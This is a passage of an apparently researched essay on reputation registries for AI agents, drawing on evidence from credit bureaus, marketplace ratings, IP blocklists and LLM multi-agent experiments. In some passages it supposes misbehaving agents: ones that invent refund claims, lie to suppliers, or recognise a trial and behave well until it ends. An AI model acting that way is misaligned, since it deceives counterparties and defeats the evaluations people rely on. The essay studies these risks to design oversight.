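De Janvry and colleagues could measure screening and deterrence separately because Genesis, a microfinance lender in Guatemala, began using a credit bureau before its borrowers knew about it. Genesis connected its 39 branches to the bureau, Crediref, between August 2001 and January 2003. In a survey that summer, none of 184 clients knew that microfinance lenders were sharing information, so any change up to that point came almost entirely from what the lender could see. In 2004 the researchers trained randomly selected borrowing groups in how the bureau worked.

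The first stage raised the proportion of clients leaving and the proportion of new clients by about 14 percentage points each among individual borrowers. Of the existing individual clients whom Genesis checked, 37% of those who then left had defaulted on loans elsewhere, compared with 21% of those who stayed. The bureau revealed defaults that Genesis had not known about, even though Genesis had visited these clients' homes and businesses and had its own history with them.

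Among new individual borrowers, the share of first loans with substantial late fees fell by 24%, and these borrowers were 53% more likely to come back for a second loan. Serious delinquency (more than two months late) did not change. Each loan officer handled 27% more loans a month, and the portfolio did not deteriorate. De Janvry and colleagues estimate that the system paid for itself in about 14 months.

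Clients who passed the check received larger loans, and the individual borrowers among them then repaid somewhat worse than before. Part of this decline was probably regression to the mean. Their default rate had been about 2%, compared with more than 4% across the institution, and some of them had been lucky. Suppliers who admit only agents with spotless records should expect a similar decline in those agents' performance.

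The second stage shows deterrence. De Janvry and colleagues compared 573 groups selected for training with 467 that were not. Some groups learned about the bureau midway through a loan, when neither they nor the lender could change the group's membership. In groups of two to five people, the proportion of loans still late at the final payment fell by 10 percentage points, from a base of about 20%. On average, only 62% of the selected groups attended, and the estimate includes those that did not, so the effect on those that attended was probably larger. The training also reached only borrowers who remained after the earlier screening, and they may have had less room to improve.

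Larger groups, known as communal banks, showed no clear improvement. Crediref reported each group's repayment as a whole, so a member of a large group had little influence over the record and could leave the effort to others. Keeping records only for each AI model creates a similar problem, because one careful operator among a thousand barely changes the model's record. The comparison with smaller groups is imperfect, because communal banks had fewer late loans to begin with and Genesis rarely checked their members in the bureau.

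The training had a less welcome effect on women, whose share of those leaving the small groups rose by 17 percentage points afterwards. Groups with more women appeared to miss more intermediate payments but had fewer loans more than two months late. Genesis cared mainly about the final payment, whereas Crediref also listed the intermediate ones. The samples were small, but the likely explanation is that groups pushed out members whose minor lapses now counted against everyone. An agent registry that recorded every late delivery could similarly lead operators to avoid difficult jobs, or to replace a slow but honest agent with a punctual but dishonest one.

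In *What If Borrowers Were Informed about Credit Reporting?*, Liao, Martin, Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence of deterrence from two field experiments. Warning borrowers about credit reporting reduced default rates by 3.7 to 7 percentage points, and the reduction was similar whether the warning came before or after they took the loan. A warning after the loan cannot change who borrows, so the borrowers must have changed their behaviour. The warnings also made people 4.1 percentage points more likely to take a loan, apparently because they expected a good record to be useful. Honest operators might likewise welcome a registry that let them take their agents' reputations to other platforms.

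### When everyone sees the same report

A shared record can also cause a default that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose a firm owes equal amounts to five lenders and could replace one of them at short notice, but not three. One lender records a late payment. If it keeps this to itself and withdraws, the firm finds a replacement. If all five see the report, even a lender who thinks the late payment was a clerical error has a reason to withdraw, because the others might withdraw first and leave the firm unable to repay. If three withdraw, the firm defaults, which appears to confirm the report.

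The purchasing agent's operator could end up in the same position. If fifty suppliers suspended the agent on the same morning because of one mistaken complaint, the operator could not deliver what it had promised its own customers and would soon receive valid complaints. The suspensions would look to an outsider like fifty separate judgements, although they were all based on the same mistaken complaint.

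A score provider could reduce this danger by showing how many separate incidents a score is based on and by not counting one supplier's refusal as further evidence against the agent when the next supplier checks. Suppliers could lower the agent's order limit before cutting it off. None of this would help if the complaint were true and serious, but in that case a registry is meant to let suppliers withdraw quickly and together.

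### What happens when records disappear

Musto's study shows how heavily lenders can depend on a single entry in a credit file. US credit bureaus have to remove bankruptcies after ten years, regardless of the borrower's current circumstances. Musto followed about 44,000 people with past bankruptcies and 20,000 without.

The removal helped people whose files were otherwise good. Those with scores between the 40th and 50th percentiles of the general population rose 19 percentile points within a year, and their bank card limits rose by about $1,800 on average. People with the lowest scores gained almost nothing because their files contained many other negative entries.

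The improvement in people's scores disappeared within about a year, and after 18 months their scores were lower than expected from their scores before the removal. They also owed more and were more likely to fall behind on their payments. Musto attributes this to excessive credit, which lenders would not have extended if they had still known about the bankruptcy.

In 2017, US bureaus removed some public records from credit files. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* reports that the people affected became 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card after a year. Their card limits rose by 6%, and so did their card debt. Some people who had never had such a record were worse off, because credit moved away from the parts of the market where the records had been common.

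Suppose, for example, that 10% of the agents in a trade have a bad record and cheat in 5% of their jobs, while the rest cheat in 0.5%. If the registry deletes the bad records, a supplier can only assume the average of 0.95%, so it will treat the more honest agents as nearly twice as risky as they are. Newcomers and small operators would suffer most if they could not otherwise prove their honesty. Seth Zimmerman, who studied the deletion of credit records in Chile with Andres Liberman and two other colleagues, makes a similar point in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable*: "policies that restrict information hurt the kinds of people you intend to help".

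### How long to keep an agent's faults

These results favour keeping records for a long time, but they concern people, who change slowly, whereas an agent can change completely in an afternoon. If an operator replaces the model that invented refund claims, a complaint from last month may predict less about the new agent than a ten-year-old bankruptcy predicts about a borrower. How long a fault stays on record should therefore depend mainly on whether its cause remains. This is another reason to discount a configuration's record sooner than its operator's.

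Deterrence doesn't require permanent records either. Suppose the earlier operator, which earns 100 a month, loses all its income for as long as a bad record lasts. Keeping the record for two years would provide 38% of the deterrent effect of a permanent record, five years would provide 70%, and ten years would provide 91%. For operators that discount the future more heavily, shorter retention periods would provide most of the effect.

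Musto found that a fixed expiry date causes a sudden jump in trust that the borrower has done nothing to earn. A dishonest operator would also know exactly how long to wait. Fading records gradually avoids the jump, but the score still rises without new evidence of good behaviour.

Operators also need a way to repair a bad record, or they may abandon it and start again under a new name. Promising them a fresh start may not be enough. *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default*, an Innovations for Poverty Action study of digital loans in sub-Saharan Africa, found that telling defaulters that repayment would restore their access to credit did not work on average, but offering them a repayment plan raised the proportion who paid anything from 16% to 25%. The equivalent for an operator might be a list of the disputed refunds, a schedule for paying them and a test that the corrected agent has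 to pass.

### From borrowers to agents

Loan defaults are unusually well suited to a shared record. A default has a date and an amount, the lender who reports it has lost money, and both sides can check it against the loan contract. An agent's unpaid invoices have the same properties, so a bureau that recorded them would probably work much as it does for loans. Other kinds of misconduct are harder to record. If an agent lies to a supplier about a rival's price, the lie leaves no trace in the supplier's accounts. If it overpays suppliers with its operator's money, the suppliers who would file the reports aren't harmed.

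A bureau can also rely on each borrower remaining one person. A borrower cannot take out loans in a thousand places at once through identical copies, or transfer their reputation to a stranger by handing over a password. Crediref collected data once a month, which is adequate when loans last ten months on average, but an agent that handles 5,000 jobs in three months would complete nearly 1,700 of them between updates.

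A credit record is a good guide only to the kind of conduct it describes. Some employers check credit reports when hiring, but *Bad Credit, No Problem?* found that removing bankruptcies from these reports had no effect on people's employment or earnings. The removed bankruptcies strongly predicted trouble with credit but not how people fared at work. A supplier should likewise be careful about using an agent's payment record to judge whether it writes safe code.

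Finally, borrowers generally know when they have missed a payment, and in Guatemala their repayment improved once they learned that other lenders would know too. Operators may not know what a misaligned agent is doing, so the evidence from credit is a better guide to deterring bad operators than misaligned agents.

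## Evidence from seller ratings

A seller rating is one buyer's opinion, given voluntarily and usually without proof, whereas a borrower and lender can both check whether a loan payment arrived. Many reports on AI agents would be more like seller ratings than loan records. Online marketplaces have collected ratings for about thirty years, long enough to show what ratings achieve among strangers and how they become uninformative.

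### What a good name is worth

Sellers with better ratings tend to get higher prices, but they may also write better descriptions and answer questions faster. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, separated the effect of ratings from these differences by having one dealer sell under several names. The dealer, who had more than 2,000 positive ratings and one negative, paired similar lots of vintage postcards. One lot from each pair, chosen at random, went on sale under the dealer's established name and the other under one of seven new names, with the same service for both.

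Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established name, or about $1.23 on a typical lot. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a discount of about 1% to a premium of about 19%. The established name sold 63% of its lots and the new names 56%. Former customers made up 17% of the bidders on the established name's lots, compared with 11% for the new names, so some of the premium may reflect personal experience instead of the public score.

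Even taken at face value, a premium of this size would deter fraud only modestly. In the earlier example, an operator earning 100 a month was assumed to lose six months' income, or 571, after a fraud. On eBay, sellers using a new name sold about 11% fewer lots at prices about 7% lower, which reduces revenue by roughly 18%. Six months of that reduction would cost the operator only about 100, although a business with thin margins would lose a larger share of its profit.

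Ratings could matter more when software does the buying. A person looking for Valentine postcards may not compare every dealer's score, but a purchasing agent can rank a thousand suppliers and always choose the first. A supplier whose score dropped slightly could then lose most of its orders. Sellers would face harsher penalties for fraud, but also for bad luck, and they would have a stronger reason to fake their ratings.

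### The first complaint

In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues gave three of the new names one or two negative comments each. Sellers with negative comments sold 14 of 35 lots, and matched sellers without them sold 16. The comments did not appear to lower prices either. The sample was small. The comments were also vague and came from accounts with no history, so buyers may have distrusted them.

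Resnick and colleagues think it more likely that most buyers never saw the comments. At the time, eBay's listings showed only the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, and buyers had to click to see more. Yet in older eBay data, an early complaint was a useful warning. Sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no complaints had a problem in 0.71% of their next sales, compared with 2.5% for similar sellers with one earlier complaint. The second figure is based on only seven bad sales, but it suggests that buyers were missing this warning because it was one click away.

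In 2003, eBay began showing the percentage of positive ratings next to the score. Cabral and Hortaçsu found that the share of negative ratings affected prices only after this change. In a later study of sellers' histories, published in 2010, they found that a seller's weekly sales growth fell from about +5% to about −8% after the first negative rating. Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first but did much less damage. Sellers with poor reputations were more likely to leave the market, and sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before they left.

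One explanation is that sellers take less care once their record is no longer perfect, or once they have decided to leave. An AI agent's operator could do the same, and would lose almost nothing by closing the agent down. A score provider should therefore watch for a sudden run of complaints about an agent whose record had been good for years, because those complaints will hardly change its lifetime average.

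A supplier's software can read every comment in a record within seconds, so a first complaint should influence software more than it influenced eBay's buyers. That helps with detection if the complaint is true, but a new agent could lose its customers over a false complaint before it has enough good reports to outweigh it.

### Silence and kindness

Nosko and Tadelis found that the median eBay seller had 100% positive ratings, and that even a seller at the tenth percentile had 98.21%. Many dissatisfied buyers leave no rating and shop elsewhere. Nosko and Tadelis therefore proposed dividing a seller's positive ratings by all of its sales, including unrated ones. If two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, the usual percentage is 99% for both. But if the first made 120 sales and the second made 200, they score 83% and 50% on the proposed measure. When eBay experimentally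 ranked sellers with higher scores on this measure higher in its search results, buyers were more likely to return.

Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) point out in *Learning from Online Ratings* that it remains unclear how many transactions it takes for ratings to reveal a seller's quality, partly because buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one.

If a supplier's software reports every job automatically, a missing report probably indicates a technical fault, and the record becomes more complete than any human marketplace's. If reporting is optional, using software gives the supplier no additional reason to spend effort warning competitors, so the alternative measure would still be useful.

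Raters who do respond may be too generous. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large online labour market where employers rate freelancers out of five. The proportion of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Some freelancers may have improved, so Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with employers' written comments. They estimated that more than half of the increase came from lower standards. Employers who called a freelancer's work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

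The marketplace also asked employers for a private opinion, which it at first showed to nobody else. About 15% said they would probably or definitely not hire the freelancer again, but fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. Average private ratings fell over the period while public ratings of the same jobs rose.

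After ten months, the marketplace began to publish averages of the private ratings, updated in batches so that freelancers usually couldn't tell which employer had given which rating. Employers therefore had little reason to fear retaliation, but the private ratings immediately began to rise, while the tone of written comments changed little. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers didn't want to harm freelancers' prospects. As bad ratings become rarer, each one does more harm, so employers become even more reluctant to give them.

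Inflation should be weaker when raters are software with fixed rules, because a program that gives three stars to every delivery that arrives two days late does so without the reluctance that inflates human ratings. Inflation could return if language models write the ratings, since they learn from text in which people praise one another, or if operators tell their agents not to offend useful partners. In either case, factual reports such as "arrived two days late" would be safer than stars because their meaning stays the same over time.

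### Buying five stars

Amazon sellers have bought reviews in private Facebook groups. In 2020, about 23 of these groups were active on a typical day, with an average of 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews per group. The reviewer buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets a refund through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, the reviewer was also offered a commission, which averaged $6.24. Because the purchase is real, Amazon labels the review as verified.

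Among roughly 1,500 products promoted in this way, the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of new reviews nearly doubled. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. Some of those sales were the reviewers' own purchases, but a brief change in Amazon's policy on deleting reviews made it possible to isolate the manipulation's effect on sales, which was large.

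Few of the sellers seem to have been good newcomers using fake reviews to get noticed, a use that might do little harm. Sellers sought reviews for only 94 of the products in their first month on sale. After sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, and average ratings ended up lower than before they started. The increase in one-star reviews was sharpest for products less than 60 days old, which suggests that the new products with bought reviews were especially bad.

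Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, describe two ways fake reviews harm buyers. The reviews steer some buyers towards worse products, and knowing that fakes exist makes others distrust high ratings that a product has earned, which also hurts honest sellers.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the promoted products' reviews, compared with 23% for similar products. It chose its targets fairly well, but the median delay was 53 days. The promoted products also kept their higher search rankings for at least two months after the campaigns ended. An AI agent that does 5,000 jobs in three months would finish nearly 3,000 in 53 days, so a registry as slow as Amazon would correct its records too late for most of the agent's customers.

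Faking ratings should be easier when both the rater and the rated are software. An Amazon seller has to recruit real people with American accounts and give each of them a product. An operator could have one of its agents buy a trivial service from another and praise it, and the payment would return to the operator's own bank account. Even if ratings were accepted only after a real payment, faking one would cost the operator little more than the transaction fee. If the registry can find out who owns the agents, it should not count large payments between agents with the same owner as independent evidence.

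### How a first job helps

Newcomers without fake reviews have to persuade someone to hire them before they have any ratings. Pallais (2013), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, tested how much difference being hired makes on oDesk, a marketplace for remote freelance work. Of 3,767 people who applied for data-entry jobs at $3 an hour or less, she hired 952 at random for up to ten hours each. She rated those who did the work, following the site's usual distribution of ratings.

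Over the next two months, the job roughly tripled the earnings of workers who had no previous experience on oDesk. Workers' prospects improved only when their ratings became public, so they benefited from the information rather than from the practice or the prestige of being chosen.

Half of the hired workers were eligible for a detailed comment instead of the usual "It was a pleasure working with" them. The detailed comment reported their speed, accuracy and punctuality, and whether they followed instructions. Pallais's ethics board allowed such comments only for workers with at least four stars, but so many workers earned five that some five-star workers were in the bottom third for accuracy. The detailed comments raised earnings on average, helping workers who had done well and hurting those who had done badly. A record of performance can thus distinguish between workers with identical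 scores.

Pallais argues that employers hire too few newcomers because they bear the cost of finding out who is good, while the worker and later employers get most of the benefit. Workers cannot pay employers to try them out, because oDesk does not allow negative wages. In 2,332 applications for online data-entry jobs, only 17% of inexperienced applicants bid below the posted budget, so the dues that theory predicts for newcomers do not always take the form of lower prices. Pallais's hiring also increased total employment in the job categories it affected most. Under plausible assumptions, the gain to the market exceeded the cost, even though nobody used the data the workers entered.

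This part of the cold start should be easier for AI agents. An operator can pay for a trial, and a score provider can run an agent through a hundred sample orders overnight. The results also apply to every copy with the same configuration, whereas a freelancer's rating describes only one person. But trials mainly test competence, such as a freelancer's typing speed, which will probably be similar in the next job. A misaligned agent might recognise the trial and behave well until it is over.

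### Taking a reputation elsewhere

The postcard dealer in the eBay experiment got no benefit from 2,000 good ratings when selling under new names, even though the stock and service were the same. An agent entering a new marketplace faces a similar problem unless it can bring its record along.

Sellers on illicit online markets, which mainly trade in drugs, have repeatedly had to carry their reputations to new sites. Police shut some markets down, and the administrators of others disappear with their customers' money. Either way, the ratings on the site are lost. Norbutas, Ruiter and Corten followed sellers who moved between these markets and found that a good record on the old market helped them on the new one, even though no court or company guaranteed the transfer. Sellers can keep the same name and sign messages with the same encryption key, so former customers and anyone who saved a copy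 of the old ratings can recognise them.

AI agents could prove continuity in the same way, and more easily. But an agent's imported record should count for less than a drug dealer's, because the agent may arrive with a different model, while a dealer who moves to a new site usually keeps the same suppliers and habits. Sellers with bad records can generate a new key and start again, so those who choose to carry their names across are probably better than average. This selection may explain part of the advantage of an imported reputation.

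Legal platforms rarely let users import ratings, so researchers have tested the idea with invented profiles. In an online survey, Teubner, Adam and Hawlitschek asked participants how far they would trust providers on sharing platforms who displayed ratings from another site. Imported ratings increased trust, and were most useful to providers who had just joined and had no ratings of their own. The effect depended on how well the two platforms matched, and if they were too different, even an excellent imported rating could reduce trust. Good ratings as a host of holiday flats are some evidence of how a person would treat guests elsewhere, but little evidence of how they drive. Participants were giving opinions about imaginary providers, so the size of the effect on actual sales could be quite different.

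The match between tasks probably matters even more for agents than for people. People carry much of their character from one job to the next, but old chat conversations predicted models' behavior far less well in agentic work than in ordinary conversation. A supplier's software could also make the opposite mistake to the survey participants and treat a score of 0.98 the same regardless of its source, because nobody had told it that the score came from writing poems.

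On the freelance site oDesk, an established worker could run an agency and take a share of its members' earnings. The agency's average rating appeared on every member's profile. Pallais reports that Stanton and Thomas found agency members were much more likely to get a first job and earned more in it. Once employers could see a member's own ratings, the agency no longer helped. Employers probably stopped relying on the agency's rating because it described other people's work. A rating the worker had earned on another site might stay useful for longer.

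The Beta rule can reproduce this pattern by giving imported reports less weight. Suppose an agent brings 95 good reports and 5 bad ones from another marketplace, and the new one counts each as a tenth of a report. The agent's first score is (9.5 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 0.875, instead of the 0.5 that other newcomers get. If it then completes 72 of 90 local jobs successfully, its score is 0.81 with the imported reports and 0.79 without them. The imported reports help the agent get its first orders, but they soon have too little effect on its score to hide mediocre work. A fraudster could also use them to get orders immediately, so a supplier might accept the score but keep the first orders small.

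Rating inflation makes imported ratings hard to interpret. In the labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied, the average rating rose from 3.74 at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. A rating of 4.8 would have been excellent at the start of that period but was slightly below average by the end. Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces for which they obtained data, though at different rates. A registry that adds up stars from different sites would therefore favour agents from the sites with the highest ratings. It could instead record how an agent compared with others doing the same kind of work on the same site at the same time, but this would require data on all those agents, which the site may refuse to share.

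An outside body can also keep the ratings, so that nobody has to import them. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks, employers can refuse to pay for work and still keep it. Workers rate employers on a separate system called Turkopticon. Employers with good reputations there paid 40% more in effective wages, because their tasks took less time and they rejected less work. They also recruited workers faster. When Turkopticon crashed, the loss mattered most to small employers with good reputations, who relied on it to compete with better-known ones. Honest small operators may therefore be a registry's strongest supporters. Turkopticon is the closest of these examples to an independent registry, although it covers only one marketplace.

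Most of this evidence concerns reputations that sellers choose to carry between platforms, and sellers will choose the good ones. Suppose a mediocre agent works on five sites and has a 50% chance of a good rating on each. It has about a 97% chance of getting at least one good rating to show, but only about a 3% chance of getting five. A supplier who sees a single good rating should ask where else the agent has worked, and discount the rating if the operator won't answer.

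A pooled record that includes every site removes the choice, which affects deterrence as well as detection. If the operator earns 100 a month, split equally among five sites, it loses about 114 when a fraud on one site costs it six months' income from that site alone. It loses 571 if all five sites use the same record and respond the same way. A false complaint would also cost an honest operator five times as much.

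## Evidence from IP and domain blocklists

Blocklists list internet addresses, or website and email domains, with a record of spam or attacks. They resemble a registry of AI agents more closely than credit bureaus or seller ratings do. They rate machine identifiers, and a new identifier costs very little. Software acts on the list, usually without human review, and the reports behind a listing can come from many networks. The owner of a listed machine may not know that malicious software is using it, much as an operator may not know what a misaligned agent is doing.

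### How a lookup works

*Shades of Grey*, by Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian, describes how a mail server checks a connecting address against a blocklist. If the address is 192.0.2.15, the server reverses it to 15.2.0.192, adds the blocklist's name to the end, and looks up the result in the system that normally translates domain names into addresses. The lookup returns a short code if the address is on the list and an error if it isn't.

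The server can then accept the email, refuse it or delay it by using a temporary error to ask the sender to try again later. Legitimate mail servers retry, but many spam programs don't. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 65 network operators in which 85% used blocklists and 59% used them to block traffic directly.

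Some lists use spamtraps, which are email addresses that no real person uses, and add any sender that writes to more than a certain number of them. A score provider could similarly run decoy shops that always deliver, so that any claim that a box never arrived would be false. This would not depend on suppliers complaining, though a capable agent might recognise the decoy. Another list, DShield, collects firewall logs and attack alerts from many organisations and publishes the addresses that cross a threshold.

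### Missed spam and blocked mail

Sinha and colleagues tested four spam lists on 1.07 million emails that reached a university network over about ten days in June 2008. To decide which emails were spam, they used SpamAssassin, a filter that combines many tests. It made few mistakes on mailboxes they had sorted by hand, although it missed about 5% of the spam. One list, NJABL, missed 98% of the spam. The published overlaps between the other three make it possible to work out how combinations of them would have performed:

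| Refuse mail if the sender is on | Spam refused | Legitimate mail refused |
|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus | 64% | 0.6% |
| SpamCop | 65% | 2.3% |
| SORBS | 35% | 9.5% |
| Spamhaus or SpamCop | 72% | 2.9% |
| Any of the three | 79% | 11.4% |
| At least two of the three | 64% | 1.0% |

The lists often flagged the same spam but rarely the same legitimate emails, so blocking every email that any list flags produces nearly as many errors as the lists' separate totals added together. About 80% of the emails were spam. For every 1,000 emails, adding SORBS to the other two lists would have stopped another 54 spam messages and another 17 legitimate ones. Requiring two lists to agree removes most of the errors but catches no more spam than Spamhaus alone.

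A registry that refused any agent with a bad mark from any provider would have the same problem. The operators in the survey used ten public lists on average. If ten providers each wrongly listed 1% of honest agents, and their mistakes were independent, an honest agent would have a 9.6% chance of being on at least one list.

All three lists missed 21% of the spam. Of the 67,442 outside senders that none of the four caught, only 100 sent the network 20 or more spam messages, and at least 80% appeared for one second. The purchasing agent that makes three false claims per supplier follows the same pattern.

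Merging finished lists would not catch senders who stay below each list's threshold. Suppose three lists each require ten spamtrap hits, and a spammer hits each list's traps six times. The spammer makes 18 hits but stays off all three lists. Score providers would have to pool their individual reports before applying the threshold, which means sharing more data than a list of offenders.

### Why one list misses so much

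Later studies of more lists found far less agreement. *Reading the Tea Leaves*, by Li, Dunn and colleagues, compared 47 feeds of suspicious IP addresses between December 2017 and July 2018. Among feeds of scanners (machines that probe others for weaknesses), 73% of the addresses appeared in only one feed. For malware, botnets, spam and attempts to exploit software flaws, the figure was over 97%.

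Even combined, the scanner feeds missed most scanners, so their low overlap does not mean that each covers its own part of the internet well. Li and colleagues tested this with a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses, where a machine that contacts many addresses in quick succession is almost certainly scanning. They saw 20.7 million scanners in three months. All nine scanner feeds together contained 1.7% of them, and only around 10% of those that had probed more than 10,000 addresses in a day.

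The feeds also listed scanners late, most with a median delay of one to three days after the scanner first appeared in the unused block. A short-lived instance of an AI agent would be gone by then.

Some entries were also wrong. Twenty-one of the feeds listed addresses belonging to popular websites, including GitHub and Dropbox. Twelve listed reserved addresses that should never appear on the public internet, which a basic check would have caught. Larger feeds were not reliably better. Li and colleagues warn that buying many feeds and using them blindly is unlikely to improve coverage much and will block innocent traffic. Many entries carried only the label "malicious" or "suspicious", which doesn't help a reader decide what to do. An agent registry would be more useful if its entries described what the agent did, such as "claimed a refund for a package that was delivered".

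More expensive lists do not seem to solve the problem. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen et al., 2020) compared two leading vendors in a market where top services cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For the 22 hacking groups both vendors claimed to track, an average of only 2.5% to 4.0% of the linked addresses, domains and malicious files appeared in both feeds. When both reported an item, the slower vendor was about a month behind on average.

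The overlap between the two vendors' feeds can be used to estimate roughly how much both missed. Over five months, the larger feed contained 13% of the smaller feed's entries, and the smaller contained 1.3% of the larger's. If each feed were a random sample of everything malicious, the larger would cover about 13% of the total, the smaller about 1.3%, and the two together about 14%. The 14% figure is probably too low, because feeds from vendors that watch different customers will overlap less than random samples would.

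Domain lists can differ just as much. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) examined real users' traffic from June 2025 and found no overlap between the domains that two popular free lists would have blocked.

Customers of the paid feeds cared more about false alarms, which waste their analysts' time, than about missed threats. In 14 interviews, Bouwman and colleagues found that customers preferred small, carefully selected feeds. Competing score providers could face the same pressure to avoid false alarms, because a supplier notices when a registry blocks a good customer but may never find out about a bad agent that the registry missed.

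### Cheap and shared addresses

Spammers can easily replace a listed address. *From Scarcity to Opportunity* (Degen, Du et al., 2025) studied the market for leased addresses and found a median price of $0.53 per address per month at a large broker, or about $136 a month for a block of 256. For leased blocks that were blocklisted during the lease, the median time to listing was 27 days, with a margin of error of 16 days. A spammer could use a block for most of a month, return it and lease another.

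Blocklists can stop a lot of spam without giving abusers or the owners of IP blocks much reason to behave better. The share of leased blocks on blocklists was still rising five months into the leases, which suggests to Degen and colleagues that malicious users do not change blocks often. They also cite research showing that spam campaigns earn most of their revenue after their domains are blocklisted. Block owners do not seem to suffer either, since a block's recent listings had no measurable effect on its asking price.

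Blocking an IP address may harm the next person to use it instead of the abuser. Ramanathan and colleagues examined 151 public blocklists and found that 53% contained addresses from ranges that internet providers reassign about once a day. These addresses stayed listed for three days on average. If an address is reassigned every day, the listing affects someone other than the abuser for about two of those three days.

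People can also share an address at the same time. One user had to solve a puzzle at every website protected by the internet company Cloudflare because somebody behind the same address was running a spam campaign. About 60% of the blocklists contained at least one shared address. For most of these addresses, Ramanathan and colleagues detected only two users, but for one they detected 78. The real numbers are probably higher, because their method counted only people using the file-sharing system BitTorrent.

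Sharing IP addresses has become very common. Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, analysed traffic to a company that delivers web content worldwide. In July 2025, 1.6% of active addresses accounted for 41% of requests over IPv4, the older internet address system. At least 50 to 100 subscribers generally shared each of these addresses. The proportion of traffic from such addresses rose from 36% in January 2024 to 45% in October 2025.

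Giotsas and Fayed point out in *One IP address, many users* that blocklists rely on the assumption that one accountable party is behind each address. This assumption also fails for AI services. Hsu and colleagues found a popular AI search engine whose addresses carried requests triggered by many users. A website that blocked such an address over one user's request would also block all the others. A standard published in May 2026 lets network operators report address ranges that customers share, but it is unclear how many will use it.

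### Rating what is harder to replace

Spammers can easily replace a blocked address, so defenders began rating things that are harder to change. West, Aviv and colleagues designed a system that rates an address by its past blocklist listings and those of its neighbours, so a spammer who moves to a nearby address does not start with a clean record. Spamhaus publishes a separate list of whole address ranges that malicious actors own or operate.

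Email filters also rate domains. A new domain costs a few dollars, but a record of good mail takes years to build, so filters can be stricter with newly registered domains, though this sends more mail from honest newcomers to spam folders. The sender's server can also sign its messages with a key tied to the domain, as agents can sign web requests, so that the domain's reputation stays with the sender even if the mail comes from a new IP address. When many customers share a domain, one customer's misconduct can damage its reputation for all of them.

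The harm from blocking a whole network depends on who else uses it. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) examines what would happen if a censor blocked whole networks to stop Snowflake, a tool that helps people evade internet censorship. The censor could block more than half of the computers that relay Snowflake traffic without affecting any of the 100 most popular domains. But adding Amazon's network to the blocklist raised the share of those domains affected from 1.37% to 5.48%, and adding Cloudflare's raised it from 8.22% to 17.81%.

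A supplier could therefore refuse all agents from a small host with a terrible record and lose little business. It would lose far more by refusing every agent that runs on Amazon's servers, so dishonest operators would have a good reason to run their agents there. Similarly, most prominent agents use models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so blocking a whole family over some of its agents' conduct would turn away a large part of the market.

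Large hosts can reduce this problem by revealing which customer is responsible. In the 2008 study, SORBS had listed six Google mail servers that sent a lot of legitimate mail. When Sinha and colleagues sent test messages through webmail, Yahoo and AOL included the sender's IP address but Gmail did not. They could not confirm that this was why SORBS listed Google's servers. Still, a blocklist operator can list an individual Yahoo user's address, but with Gmail it has to either list the server or let the spam through. A company that hosts AI agents could avoid this problem by attaching a stable identifier for each customer to its agents' requests.

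### How long a listing should last

A listing should expire when the identifier is likely to have passed to someone else. For a home internet address, that may be after a day. A signing key or domain can stay with the same operator for years, so complaints about it can remain useful for longer, provided the registry checks for changes of ownership.

Security companies identify malicious files by their hashes. Files with the same hash have the same contents, so an entry stays accurate, and Li and colleagues found that feeds of hashes add entries but never remove them. A permanent record could similarly be attached to the hash of an agent's configuration with little risk to innocent parties, but an operator could escape the record by making a trivial edit to the configuration.

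The response can also depend on how precisely the identifier picks out the culprit. Ramanathan and colleagues suggest that a network flooded with malicious traffic should block every listed address, even shared ones, whereas a spam filter should only delay mail from shared addresses. Likewise, a supplier could refuse an agent whose operator has a record of false refund claims. If the complaints concern only the agent's host, the supplier could accept the order but ask for proof before paying any refund.

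## Experiments with language-model agents

The evidence from lending, marketplaces and blocklists is about people, or machines that people control directly. A language model might ignore a bad score that would worry a human seller, or it might use a complaints system to attack its rivals. Researchers have begun to test both possibilities in simulations where language-model agents trade, compete or help one another and can find out how others have behaved.

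### Reputation and cooperation

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called RepuNet on 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. After each encounter, an agent writes a short opinion of its partner, rates the partner from −1 to 1, and decides whether to keep it as a contact. The agent can also gossip about the partner to other agents.

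The agents played three games. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The second was a voluntary energy-saving scheme. In the third, an investor gave money to an agent that had promised to share the proceeds. The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

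| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

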